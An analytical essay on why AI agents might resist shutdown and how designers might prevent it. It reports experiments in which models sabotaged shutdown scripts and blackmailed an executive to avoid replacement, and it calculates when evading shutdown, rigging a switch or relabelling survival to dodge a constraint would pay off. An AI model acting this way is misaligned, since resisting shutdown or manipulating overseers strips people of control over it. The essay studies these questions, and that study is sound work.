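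This works only if the agent cares about more than its task. If unit 7 cares only about coffee, it learns from a request mainly that a shutdown is more likely. Suppose the request raises the probability of a shutdown from 0.3 to 0.9. With no stand-in, leaving the switch alone now scores 0.09 and disabling it still scores 0.88, so the robot has more reason to resist than before. Thorstad recognises that an agent with little concern for people's preferences might ignore their requests, but he says that defenders have to argue that such agents are likely. That seems fair if they are predicting a catastrophe, but it doesn't affect Russell's claim about what follows when coffee is an agent's only objective. The remaining dispute is over how closely the machines that people actually train will resemble the coffee robot.

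Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar give a reason to expect an agent to avoid shutdown even if training goes well. They assume that the agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that produces the best behaviour in the situations it meets in training. If it is never shut down in training, those reward functions can assign any value to being off. A swapping argument like Turner and colleagues' then shows that most of them favour staying on, if the agent is patient enough and has many states it can keep returning to.

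Thorstad rejects the assumption. A person who has learned not to steal, he argues, doesn't have to learn separately not to steal an unattended albino snake. Modern systems also generalise from features of situations, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake probably wouldn't steal an albino one. He is right that "equally likely" is a poor description of how such systems learn. But what they learn about shutdown depends on which earlier situations they treat as similar. A delivery robot that has learned to follow instructions and get around obstacles might treat a shutdown request as either one. Thorstad agrees that including plenty of shutdown requests in training could improve safety.

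Another approach is to train agents not to favour longer runs, even when a longer run would help with the task. Thorstad describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds where pressing a button made the run longer. The agents learned to choose more or less at random between shorter and longer runs, although a longer run would often have given them more coins. They also learned to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whatever time they had. Thorstad objects that such agents pass up benefits that an ordinary agent would collect, and that the loss grows without limit as more coins become available only in longer runs. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends partly on how often agents without this training would resist shutdown.

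## Conditional and categorical desires in machines that can be switched off

If staff switch unit 7 off at ten and nobody brings the coffee, the robot's goal has failed. The goal covers times when the robot is off, so a shutdown can make it fail. Many human desires are different. Someone who wants a soft pillow tonight wants it only on the assumption that she will be alive then. The philosopher Bernard Williams distinguished these two kinds of desire in "The Makropulos Case" (1973), an essay about whether it would be good to live forever.

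### Williams's distinction

Williams was answering the Roman poet Lucretius. According to course notes from Pomona College, Lucretius argued that death can't be bad because the dead have no desires to frustrate. Williams accepted that we have many desires only on the assumption that we will be alive, and called these conditional. The notes' examples are breathing, getting a good night's sleep and not being in pain.

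But Williams also considered a man who is thinking about suicide, considers his future and decides to go on living. The desire behind his decision can't be one that assumes he will be alive, because it settles whether he will be. Williams called such a desire categorical.

The essay takes its title from a play by Karel Čapek. The play's heroine, Elina Makropulos, has used an elixir to stay 42 for 300 years. Everything bores her, so she stops taking the elixir and dies. In Williams's terms, she has run out of categorical desires. She might still want a warm room and no headaches, but those desires would give her no reason to take another dose.

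Whether a desire is categorical is a separate question from whether it is *de se*, or about oneself. Suppose a historian wants her history of the town finished and doesn't mind who finishes it. She would still want this if she learned that she was about to die, so her desire is categorical even though it isn't about herself. It gives her a reason to stay alive if nobody else can read her notes. Her desire to be comfortable is about herself, but it is probably conditional.

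### Four goals for a delivery robot

A robot's goal can be personal or impersonal, and it can be categorical or depend on the robot's running.

| | Categorical | Conditional on running |
|---|---|---|
| **Personal** | "I fetch the coffee." Opposes shutdown until the coffee arrives, even with a stand-in | "While I am running, I fetch what I am asked for." Does not oppose shutdown |
| **Impersonal** | "The coffee is fetched." Opposes shutdown unless there is a good enough stand-in | "While I am running, the coffee is fetched, whoever fetches it." Does not oppose shutdown |

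A robot that wants the coffee fetched and a robot that wants to fetch what it is asked for while it is running will normally both go and get the coffee. They differ when a technician is about to switch them off. Shutdown would make the first robot fail at its goal, but not the second, whose goal applies only while it is running. The second robot also has no reason to put the cup somewhere safe before it loses power, so the coffee might spill.

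Both conditional goals contain an "I", since the condition is that *I* am running. Even the impersonal one counts as irreducibly *de se* by the test drawn from Lewis, because in a world where unit 7 is off and the second robot is on, it can assign different values to being one robot and being the other. So a desire can be irreducibly first-personal and still give a robot no reason to avoid shutdown.

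The conditional goals are harder to put into numbers. An expected-utility calculation needs a value for every outcome, and a goal that applies only "while I am running" doesn't include one for being off. If being off scores 0, unit 7 is back to comparing 0.63 with 0.88, and it disables its switch. If being off scores 1, on the argument that a robot that is off never breaks the rule, unit 7 would do best to switch itself off immediately.

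A conditional desire needs something in between. Designers could give shutdown the same score the robot would have expected if it had stayed on, or they could build the robot not to compare running with being off. AI safety researchers have proposed designs of both kinds, as well as one that deliberately gives shutdown the top score.

### Crediting the robot for a shutdown

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first sign that it is turning against people. The AI has an obvious reason to seize the detonator first. If it valued the explosion exactly as much as carrying on, it would have no such reason, and it would probably leave the explosives alone because that is simpler.

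Armstrong achieves this by tying the explosion to a random event, such as a quantum measurement. He groups the possible worlds that share a history up to that event. Within each group, he adjusts the utilities of the worlds with an explosion so that their average equals that of the worlds without one. He proves that, before the event, the AI will make the same decisions however likely the explosion is. The designers don't have to understand the AI's utility function, because the adjustment works on any utility function.

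Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, apply the idea to a shutdown button. Their agent acts, sees whether anyone has pressed the button, and acts again. It follows a normal utility function *U*<sub>N</sub> if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, it follows a function *U*<sub>S</sub> that rewards shutting down, plus a correction that depends on its first action *a*:

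*f*(*a*) = E[*U*<sub>N</sub> | no press; *a*] − E[*U*<sub>S</sub> | press; *a*]

The first term compensates the agent for what it would have expected without the press. The second removes any bonus for shutting down.

Suppose unit 7 works alone and *U*<sub>S</sub> is 1 for shutting down properly. If it leaves its switch alone, the correction is 0.9 − 1, so a shutdown is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The two actions score:

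- Leave the switch: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.90
- Disable the switch: 0.88

Unit 7 leaves the switch alone. The scores are the same as with a stand-in of reliability 0.9, but there is no stand-in here, and the coffee's real chance of arriving is still 0.63. The robot's beliefs haven't changed either. It can be certain that the switch is its own and that the coffee won't come after a shutdown.

The correction must be updated as the agent's prospects change. Soares and colleagues point out that an initially indifferent agent might then win the lottery, giving it a reason to avoid shutdown. If unit 7's credit stayed fixed at 0.9 and a newly repaired lift made delivery certain, leaving the switch alone would score 0.97 and disabling it 0.98. If a flood on the stairs cut the chance of delivery to 0.5, the robot would gain by shutting itself down.

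Even with the right correction, the agent chooses as if it believed that nobody would press the button. Suppose unit 7 could call the kitchen and ask for someone to be sent if unit 7 shuts down, and that making the call is as bad for it as losing 0.01 of a coffee. The call might add 0.27 to the coffee's real chance of arriving, but unit 7 wouldn't make the call.

A stranger problem arises when the agent can link the button to bad luck. In an example from Soares and colleagues, an agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches the coin, its expected score is 5. But the agent could build a small arm that presses its button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the agent's expected score given no press would be 10. The correction would therefore give it 10 after tails as well. Unit 7 could raise its score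 from 0.9 to 1 in the same way, by rigging its switch to trip whenever it spilled the cup.

Soares and colleagues compare this to what Lewis called "managing the news" and suggest that counterfactual reasoning might prevent it. After tails, the agent would then get the credit it would have got if the button had stayed unpressed. Since the coin would still have landed tails, that credit would be zero and the arm would be useless. They leave the details to later work.

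Soares and colleagues think another problem is harder to fix. An indifferent agent that writes software for construction machinery won't accept even the slightest inconvenience to make sure the machines stop when someone presses the button. If the machines can't stop, *U*<sub>S</sub> falls, but the correction makes up the loss. Armstrong thought a self-improving AI would normally replace one indifferent utility function with another, though he warned that this wasn't guaranteed. Soares and colleagues say a later version of his method avoids the problem with the machinery but still makes agents act as if they had false beliefs.

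### No preference between longer and shorter runs

Thornley proposes that an agent have no preference between running for longer and running for less time. Thorstad states the condition as Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, and the agent prefers one trajectory to another only if both have the same length. Unit 7 would prefer an hour's run with coffee to an hour's run without, but would have no preference between an hour's run with coffee and a ten-minute run without.

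Thornley distinguishes indifference from a preferential gap, which is a lack of preference that persists when one option improves slightly. Someone who can't choose between teaching and nursing probably won't decide on nursing because it pays £10 a year more. If she were truly indifferent, she would choose nursing for the extra £10. With a preferential gap, a repaired lift or nine extra deliveries would not make unit 7 prefer the longer run, so designers would have no credit to recalculate.

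POST covers only preferences between histories, so the robot also needs a way to compare gambles over them. Thorstad describes a fully trained agent as doing the best it can for each possible length of run. If unit 7 runs for the full hour, it has a 0.9 chance of bringing the coffee if it leaves the switch alone and a 0.88 chance if it disables it. A shortened run brings no coffee, and the robot has no preference between a shortened run and a full one, so it should leave the switch alone.

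This depends on the 0.02 that unit 7 loses by disabling the switch. The training by Cullen and colleagues, described earlier, rewards agents for varying the length of their runs. Their measure of neutrality is 1 when an agent makes two possible lengths equally likely and 0 when it always produces the same one. If disabling the switch caused no loss, a robot that chose at random would disable it about half the time.

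Thorstad compares these agents to a man who argues that he shouldn't pay his taxes. He reasons that he will wish he had kept the money whether or not he goes to jail, but he ignores that paying makes jail less likely. The agents similarly do their best for each run length but ignore that they can change it, so they miss coins that only a longer run would bring.

According to Thorstad, Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the loss and accept that the total number of coins is closer than their own measure to what people ordinarily mean by usefulness. The loss seems tolerable for an office robot when staff can decide how long it should run, since they can leave it on if they want more coffee. The objection matters more for a robot that must protect its own ability to work when nobody is available to do it, for example by dodging a falling shelf.

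### Wanting to be shut down

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose giving an AI the single final goal of being shut down, the opposite of a final desire to survive. The AI does useful work because its designers put obstacles between it and shutdown, and remove them in return for completed tasks. Unit 7 might fetch coffee all morning because staff have promised to switch it off at noon.

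The obstacles can also act as tripwires. Designers who worry that an AI will learn to hack could put its shutdown button behind a cryptographic lock. If the AI learned to hack, it would open the lock and shut itself down.

Goldstein and Robinson also think such an AI would be less likely to keep checking that it had succeeded. An AI with the goal of making a thousand paperclips can never be quite certain that it has made them, so it may go on counting or making more. An AI that has shut down can't go on doing anything. At least if shutting down means ceasing to exist, it also can't wrongly believe that it has succeeded, because any agent that is thinking can be certain that it exists. This certainty is *de se*. A robot that had forgotten it was unit 7 would know "I am still running" without knowing whether unit 7 was still running.

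The main objection, from Soares and colleagues, is that an agent that values shutdown too highly might do harm to make people press the button. Suppose unit 7 wants only to be off by the end of the hour, and staff will switch it off after it delivers the coffee, so delivering the coffee gives it a 0.9 chance of being off in time. If blocking the lift would raise that chance to 0.95, it should block the lift.

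Goldstein and Robinson reply that designers can make misbehaviour a worse route to shutdown than work. They suggest a "slow shutdown", which cuts the AI's computing power until it is almost off and can do nothing to speed up the process. If staff punished blocking the lift with a slow shutdown that lasted beyond the hour, blocking the lift would score 0 and unit 7 would deliver the coffee. If designers get the obstacles wrong, they can switch the AI off and try again. This is a good answer for a blocked lift, but it is less reassuring if the AI can do irreversible damage before anyone responds. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* makes the related point that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk and needs a relatively safe way to destroy itself.

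The goal could also go wrong in training. An AI rewarded for pressing a shutdown button might come to value pressing the button, and disconnect the button so that it could keep pressing it. An AI that wanted only a temporary shutdown might first set up defences to stop people from permanently disabling it while it was off. And a shutdown-seeking AI might resist attempts to change its goal, because without the goal it would be less likely to shut down. Goldstein and Robinson accept this last point but argue that the AI would still be safe. They also think the shutdown goal would be easier to train than utility indifference, which requires a precise balance between two sets of values.

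### Barring a robot from reasoning about its own existence

Mao (2026), in *Existential Indifference*, tries to remove any interest in survival. An agent is existentially indifferent if, whenever two states of the world differ only in whether the agent is operating, the difference in their utility equals the difference in how well they achieve its final goal *G*:

*U*(*s*) − *U*(*s*′) = *G*(*s*) − *G*(*s*′)

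This rules out a final desire to survive, but Russell's coffee robot has no such desire and still disables its off switch. Mao accepts that an indifferent agent may protect itself to achieve its goal. In one of Mao's examples, a system that has spent five years preserving human knowledge would support a better successor but might resist a shutdown it judged unjustified.

A further proposal, the Truncated Self-Reference Constraint, restricts the agent's reasoning. The agent may work out which actions serve its goal, but it may not treat "I continue to exist" as something its plans can affect. Mao favors a prohibition over a preference against survival because other considerations can outweigh a preference.

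Such a constraint can fail in cases like that of the robot in the basement, which doesn't know that it is unit 7. The robot disables the switch labelled 7 without reasoning about its own existence, so the constraint doesn't apply, and the robot still prevents its own shutdown.

Mao recognises a similar weakness. A capable agent might avoid the prohibition by describing its survival as "task continuity" or "resource availability". The basement robot, by contrast, doesn't know that it is reasoning about itself, so it hasn't relabelled anything.

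As one remedy, Mao considers banning reasoning about anything that varies with the agent's own operation, whatever the agent calls it. This would cover the switch labelled 7, but someone other than the robot would have to identify the switch as the robot's own. The ban could also cover the building's electricity supply, in which case a delivery robot would sometimes wait a long time for a lift because it couldn't reason about power cuts.

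Mao also proposes rewarding agents for being replaceable and for helping people to shut them down. A strong enough reward might keep the basement robot away from the panel, but the robot would then be staying away because of its desires. Mao reports that training a model on 500 synthetic texts changed how it wrote about its own ending, but Mao did not test whether the model would resist shutdown.

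The basement robot is also a problem for conditional desires. Suppose it wants the coffee fetched, by anyone, while it is itself running. It treats its own shutdown as no loss, but it gives only a 0.1 credence to being unit 7. Given that it keeps running, the coffee has about a 0.65 chance of being fetched if it leaves the switch labelled 7 alone, and disabling the switch scores 0.88. So it disables the switch, and would leave it alone only if it were more than about 95% sure that it was unit 7. For this robot, the belief "I am the one who will be shut down" removes the reason to prevent the shutdown. The same is true of a robot that follows POST one length at a time, if the lengths are those of its own run.

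Utility indifference can avoid the problem if designers attach the credit to a particular switch. Suppose the robot gets the credit whenever staff use the switch labelled 7. Leaving that switch alone then scores 0.90 and disabling it scores 0.88, whichever robot it thinks it is. If the designers attached the credit to "my shutdown" instead, the robot would again have to work out its number before it had a reason to leave the switch alone.

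## Uncertainty about which running copy will be shut down

The robot in the basement could learn its number from its casing, but a copy of a program may have no such label to check. Suppose the office moves its robots' control software to a server and runs *N* instances of one program, each with one coffee to deliver. Staff need to free some memory, so they tell every instance that they will stop one of the *N* before it finishes. Nothing in an instance's memory distinguishes it from the others.

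If staff pick the process by lottery, each of the *N* instances has a known 1/*N* chance of being picked, and that should be its credence in "I am the one who will be shut down." But suppose the notice names process 7, and no instance can read its own process number. The process staff will stop is now certain, so there is no lottery to base a probability on. A credence of 1/*N* still seems natural, but it needs an argument.

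### Dr. Evil's duplicate

In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, the philosopher Adam Elga (2004) imagines that Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from a battlestation on the moon when he gets a message from the Philosophy Defense Force. The Force has made a duplicate of him, called Dup, and put him in a replica of the battlestation. Dup is having exactly the same experiences as Dr. Evil, including reading this message. If Dup acts as if to surrender, the Force will treat him well, and otherwise it will torture him. Dr. Evil knows that the Force never lies. He doesn't care what happens to duplicates, but he very much wants to avoid torture himself. Elga argues that he should think he is as likely to be Dup as Dr. Evil, and should therefore surrender.

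Elga's general rule is that two centred worlds deserve equal credence if they belong to the same possible world and the individuals marked in them can't tell their situations apart. The rule doesn't require you to take seriously the idea that you are a lone brain in a vat, because that would be a different possible world from the one you believe you are in. The instances on the server, however, know that they share a world.

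The argument for the rule concerns a man called Al. He knows that while he sleeps, researchers will toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads, and will duplicate him however it lands. In the morning, Al and the duplicate wake up in states that neither can tell apart. Elga makes three claims about Al's credence in heads when he wakes:

1. It should be 10%, because he has learned nothing about the coin.
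2. It should stay at 10% if he learns that he is Al, because the duplication happens either way.
3. It should also stay at 10% if he learns that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate.

The second claim implies that "heads, and I am Al" is a ninth as likely as "tails, and I am Al". The third implies that it is also a ninth as likely as "tails, and I am the duplicate". The two tails possibilities are therefore equally likely, and since tails has a probability of 90%, each gets 45%. The two heads possibilities get 5% each. Al should therefore be 50% confident that he is Al, and since the coin had no bearing on who he is, he should be just as confident without the coin toss.

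To support the third claim, which is the controversial one, Elga imagines that the researchers let only one of the two wake up, Al if the coin lands heads and the duplicate if it lands tails. Whoever wakes knows exactly what Al learns in the third claim. Elga thinks he still has no new evidence about the coin, since somebody was going to wake up feeling like this either way. Whoever wakes also remembers being Al, so if that memory were a reason to conclude that the coin landed heads, he would conclude this however it landed, even though heads had only a 10% chance.

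### Weatherson's objection

Weatherson (2005) replies in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* that Elga treats ignorance as if it were a known probability. A gambler at a fair roulette wheel doesn't know where the ball will land, but has a good reason to give each slot the same precise probability. Someone wondering whether there will be a war in twenty years has no such reason to choose any precise probability. Weatherson thinks not knowing who you are is more like not knowing about the war.

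Weatherson applies this to the version in which only one person wakes up, using a horse race as an analogy. Mack rolls a fair die and bets on the horse with that number in a race of six. Jane knows this, but knows nothing about the horses. At first, her credence that the die landed on two should be 1/6. Then she hears Mack celebrating a win. She can now infer that the die landed on two if and only if horse two won. Since she has no idea how likely horse two was to win, her credence about the die becomes as vague as her opinion of the horses. Similarly, whoever wakes up after the coin toss learns that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al. Even if he has no reason to raise or lower his credence in heads, Weatherson denies that this is a reason to keep it at exactly 10%.

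Weatherson represents a vague credence by a range of probabilities. Treating Al and the duplicate alike then requires only that "I am Al" and "I am the duplicate" get the same range, such as 0.2 to 0.8. He also shows that under Elga's rule, each of infinitely many numbered duplicates would have zero credence in having any particular number but be certain of having one. That problem needn't arise in the office, because a server runs a finite number of instances, but the objection about vagueness applies even with two.

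If Weatherson is right, Elga's argument doesn't show that an instance must assign a credence of exactly 1/*N* to being process 7. Staff could avoid the dispute by picking the copy to shut down with a lottery, since 1/*N* would then be an ordinary known chance.

### How many copies make evasion pointless

Suppose an instance can evade the shutdown by moving itself to a spare machine. This saves it if it is the target and achieves nothing otherwise. Either way, it uses computing time that the instance values at 0.02 of a delivered coffee. A running instance delivers its order with probability 0.9, and to begin with, nobody takes over the order of an instance that staff stop. With a credence of 1/*N* in being the target, the expected gain from evading is

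0.9/*N* − 0.02

The gain is positive when *N* is below 45. It is 0.07 with ten instances and −0.011 with 100. The required credence is therefore 1/45, or about 0.022. This is lower than the credence the basement robot needed, because this shutdown is certain to happen.

As with unit 7 working alone, a personal goal gives the same result as an impersonal one.

Now suppose another instance takes over the stopped instance's order and delivers it with probability 0.8. With the impersonal goal, evasion raises the order's chance of arriving only from 0.8 to 0.9, so the expected gain is

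0.1/*N* − 0.02

This is positive only when *N* is below 5. With a personal goal, the limit stays at 45, because a delivery by another instance doesn't satisfy that goal. Another instance taking over has the same effect as the stand-in at the counter, but here the instance's doubt about whether it is the target reduces the benefit of evading further. If there are ten instances, an instance with the personal goal should evade, but one with the impersonal goal should stay where it is.

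Weatherson's objection makes these limits less precise when the notice names process 7. With ten instances and no takeover, each might reasonably have a credence ranging from 0.01 to 0.5 that it is process 7. Evasion would lose a little at the bottom of this range and gain a lot at the top, so the instance couldn't decide what to do from the calculation alone.

If Elga is right, staff could discourage evasion by running more copies. Fifty instances with the same evidence would each have a credence of 0.02 in being process 7, and none would find it worthwhile to move. In practice, this would stop working as soon as an instance found a way to read its own number. Dr. Evil could similarly have protected himself by filling his battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats that shared his experiences and faced torture if they *did* surrender. The Force could have responded with thousands of its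 own, and Dr. Evil with millions. Elga disliked the thought that the fate of the Earth might depend on such a "brain race".

### Copies that decide alike

The calculation so far treats each instance's choice in isolation. But if the instances run the same program on the same evidence, and their decisions involve no randomness, they will all make the same choice. An instance that decides to evade can therefore infer that all *N* are evading.

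For the impersonal goal, we can add up the results. If everyone evades, exactly one of them was the target, so evasion saves one order and gains 0.9. Everyone also pays 0.02, for a total of 0.02*N*. The net gain is

0.9 − 0.02*N*

which is again positive when *N* is below 45. This is just *N* times the gain for a single instance, so the two always have the same sign. With ten instances, for example, the total gain is 0.7, ten times 0.07. In the case with a takeover, the total is 0.1 − 0.02*N*, and the limit is again 5.

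Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent should count the results of choices that match its own but that it doesn't cause. They can still agree about what the agent should do here, because both ways of counting give the same limit.

The total doesn't depend on the instance's credence that it is the target, because evading saves one order and makes *N* instances bear the loss, whichever of them is doing the calculation. So an instance that has an impersonal goal and counts its copies' choices along with its own doesn't need Elga's rule, and Weatherson's objection doesn't apply to it. An instance with a personal goal still needs the credence. If it cares only about its own delivery, then even when all the copies evade together, it gains 0.9 if it is the target and nothing if another instance is.

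The two ways of counting agree only if the evasions don't interfere with each other. Suppose staff must recover the memory, so if the target gets away they stop an instance that hasn't moved, or one at random if all have moved. For the impersonal goal, evading is now a waste, because it only changes who doesn't get their coffee. But with a personal goal and between 2 and 44 instances, each instance does better by moving, whatever the others do. If they all reason this way, staff still stop one at random, and every instance has lost 0.02 without being any safer than if none had moved. An instance that took into account that its copies would choose as it does would stay put.

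### What a language model might mean by "I"

Instances of a delivery program are easy to count because the office has defined an instance as one process with one order. If the program is a language model that handles each order in a separate conversation, the instances share a file of weights (the numbers that training produced), and "I" could refer to several different things.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers asks what someone chatting to a language model is talking to. He describes it as a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, meaning its behaviour can be interpreted as if it had beliefs and desires. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes his warning that such states are "cheap", since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has them. So his question arises even if language models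 don't have minds.

According to Congdon, Chalmers considers four candidates. The first is the model itself, but its weights are numbers that do nothing until a computer runs them. The second is the hardware running the model. However, a provider may process parts of one conversation on different machines without the user noticing, so a single chat would involve several speakers.

The third candidate is a virtual instance, which is the model as it runs on one conversation, on whichever machines. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, a forum post, recounts Chalmers's comparison with an Amazon shopping cart, which is a single thing to the shopper although machines around the world implement it. But a provider can switch models in the middle of a conversation, for example from a fast model to one that reasons for longer. Chalmers therefore prefers a fourth candidate, the thread, which is a series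 of instances that each receive the conversation so far from the one before. He compares this to the view that a person continues as long as their memories and psychology do.

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) argues that the virtual instance is the better answer, even if a conversation can then involve several minds, one for each model. Congdon goes further, pointing out that one could in principle switch models after every token, the small piece of text a model produces at each step, and still get a coherent reply. He concludes that if threads exist at all, they exist at the scale of the computation that produces a single token.

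"I" could also refer to a persona, a character such as the helpful assistant that most chatbots present. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) describes two versions of this idea, and both identify personas with regions of a model's internal states. On the instance-persona view, the candidate mind is a stretch of one virtual instance that stays within one such region. On the model-persona view, it includes every stretch that falls in that region, in any conversation with the same model. In Congdon's example, a user tells a chatbot to act as a Python interpreter, a program that runs code. That instruction would end the instance-persona but not necessarily the model-persona.

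### Which events count as a shutdown

Each answer gives a different list of events that an agent would describe as its own shutdown.

| What "I" refers to | The reply ends | A different model takes over the conversation | Staff end the conversation for good | Staff delete every copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The computation behind one reply | Yes | Already over | Already over | Already over |
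| The conversation, as a thread | No | No | Yes | Not if another model continues the conversation |
| The conversation, as a virtual instance | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A persona across one model's conversations | No | Not if it appears in other conversations | Not if it appears in other conversations | Yes |
| The weights | No | No | No | Yes |

If staff stop a conversation but keep the record, the thread can resume, because any instance that later receives the record is a successor. Stopping process 7 would then be more like pausing the thread than ending it for good, provided somebody restarted it.

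In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), Hao and Ho tested whether what a model says "I" refers to affects what it says about being replaced. They trained separate versions of five models to say that "I" refers to the weights, the running process, the model family, the goal or the preferences. The training texts described what each of these was and when it ended, but contained no wishes or value judgments. In one test, staff proposed to shut down the model's deployment, delete its parameters and give its work to a substitute that could do the job equally well. Without this training, the models approved 47% of the time when the substitute was an identical deployment and 58% when it was unrelated.

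The versions that identified with their weights approved an identical substitute 74% of the time and an unrelated one 18% of the time. Those that identified with the running process approved them only 11% and 5% of the time, respectively. This is the expected pattern, since the same weights continue in an identical substitute but the running process ends in both cases.

The coffee argument doesn't explain these refusals, because the replacement would do the work just as well. Hao and Ho emphasise that the training supplied no goal of self-preservation. But a statement about what "I" refers to gives no reason to refuse a replacement without a preference for keeping that thing. The models may have acquired this preference in earlier training, or they may simply have learned how a character with such an identity would be likely to answer. The models were also stating choices in imagined situations,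 which may not predict what a model would do with real control over its process.

### Why an impersonal goal makes this less important

Suppose that when one of the *N* instances on the server is stopped, another instance of the same model takes over its order and delivers it with probability 0.8. The table shows how many instances there can be before evasion stops being worthwhile. In the last row, the agent values its own continued operation as much as one delivered coffee.

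| What the agent wants | "I" refers to this instance | "I" refers to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| The orders arrive (impersonal goal) | Evade below 5 | Evade below 5 |
| I deliver the orders (personal goal) | Evade below 45 | Evade below 5 |
| I keep running (final desire to survive) | Evade below 50 | Never evade |

If "I" refers to the weights, the instance that takes over is also "me", so its delivery satisfies the personal goal. Stopping one instance also doesn't frustrate a desire for the weights to keep running, because they are still running in other instances. For the impersonal goal, it doesn't matter what "I" refers to, because that doesn't change the chance that the coffee arrives.

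Changing the model gives the same result. Suppose staff want to move a conversation to a newer model, which would raise the probability of delivering the coffee from 0.9 to 0.92. An agent with the impersonal goal should welcome this. So should an agent with a personal goal that thinks of itself as the thread, since it would still be the one delivering. But an agent with a personal goal that thinks of itself as the virtual instance has a reason to resist, because the change would reduce its own chance of delivering from 0.9 to 0.

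Having an impersonal goal is also different from identifying with the goal, as some of Hao and Ho's models did. Hao and Ho defined a self that identifies with its goal as ending only when no system pursues that goal. If staff replaced a good coffee-delivery program with one that tried hard but usually spilled the cup, such a self would survive, because the new program would still be pursuing the goal. An agent that only wanted the coffee to arrive would have a reason to object.

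Whatever its goal, an instance that thinks of itself as the weights may still not know which process its commands control, because the same weights run in every process. If only process 7 needs to move, the instance is in the same position as the basement robot deciding whether to drive into the duct.

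## What shutdown experiments on language models show

Experimenters usually tell a language model outright that it is the one to be shut down, so it doesn't face the basement robot's problem. The earliest tests were questionnaires. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) reports a finding by Perez and colleagues (2023) that models with more training from human feedback stated stronger preferences for avoiding shutdown. In the 2026 paper's own experiment, a small model chooses between KEEP and STOP. The paper cautions that choosing KEEP does not demonstrate a survival objective, motive or intention.

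The caution is needed because different desires can lead to the same resistance, as with unit 7 working alone. An experiment can tell these desires apart only by changing something relevant to some of them but not others, such as which system would be shut down or whether the work would continue.

### Interrupting an unfinished task

In May 2025, Palisade Research gave models maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs with no instruction to allow it, and in 7 of 100 with one. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues later extended the test to thirteen models. Thorstad reports that the three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

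Like unit 7 when it works alone, these models still had problems to solve and no reason to think that anyone else would solve them. Palisade mainly varied the instruction. In Thorstad's account, a request to comply cut resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that compliance took priority over any other instruction cut its resistance to 2%. Chin puts Grok 4's resistance at about 90% under the strengthened instruction. The two may be describing different versions of the test, since Palisade placed the instruction in the user's message in some runs and in the system prompt, a developer's standing instructions to a model, in others. Either way, the rates measure how strong an instruction is relative to whatever makes the model resist, but they don't identify what that is.

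Palisade also told models that they would never run again after the shutdown. Chin reports that resistance rose and that Palisade labelled this "survival behaviour". But permanence can matter even to an agent that cares only about its task. Such an agent would have less reason to resist a shutdown if it expected to be restarted in time to finish the task.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reran a version of the test in 2025, mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, whereas Palisade counted only successful sabotage. Each row of the table covers 1,000 runs.

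| What the team told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| To allow a shutdown if a warning appeared | 84% |
| That allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it after staff wiped it | 100% |
| To shut down after it had submitted its answers, with no priority instruction | 100% |

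The team's clearer instructions also ended resistance in o3 and o4-mini over 500 runs. Thorstad takes these results as a reason not to conclude much from Palisade's findings where a shutdown request is clear. The threat of wiping the model is also relevant to the "never run again" result, because here the permanence of the shutdown made no difference once the model knew which instruction took priority.

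The last row is close to the test of unit 7 after delivery, when it has a reason to resist only if it has a final desire to survive. Gemini 2.5 Pro never resisted in 1,000 runs, and neither did o3 or o4-mini in 500 each. If the runs were independent, the true rate is unlikely to be above about 0.3% for Gemini or 0.6% for the other two. However, unit 7 could disable its switch after delivery without giving anything up, whereas these models would have had to disobey a request. The result rules out a desire to survive that regularly outweighs obedience in this setting, but not a weaker one. Detecting a weaker desire would require an automatic shutdown that the model could prevent without disobeying anyone.

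The team concluded that unclear instructions explained the resistance better than a survival drive did. That is a good reason to doubt that the models have a final desire to survive, but it does not count against Russell's coffee argument, because a model that gets round a shutdown when it still has maths problems to submit is behaving as he said a machine with a task would.

### A successor with the same goals

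Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study, from June 2025, put 16 models from several developers in charge of a fictional company's email. In a scenario Chin describes, the model learned that an executive planned to shut the model down later that day and was having an affair. Several models, including Claude Opus 4, threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. The researchers had deliberately removed less harmful options, and they had not seen this behaviour in real use.

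In one variation of the blackmail experiment, the researchers gave the models no explicit goal, and the company's messages said that the replacement had exactly the same goals and performed better. Most models still resorted to blackmail. An agent that cared only about the company's work should have accepted the change, because the replacement would have done that work at least as well.

The models' written reasoning suggests several explanations. Some models doubted that the replacement had the same goals, and an agent with an impersonal goal will resist replacement if it thinks its stand-in is unreliable. Others reasoned that shutting them down must be bad for the company because they had served it well. Others simply asserted that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic's researchers suspected a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning and suspicion of the set-up. The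 variation weakens the simplest version of the task-completion explanation, but a model may not believe what the experimenters' email said about its successor.

### Changing whose replacement it is

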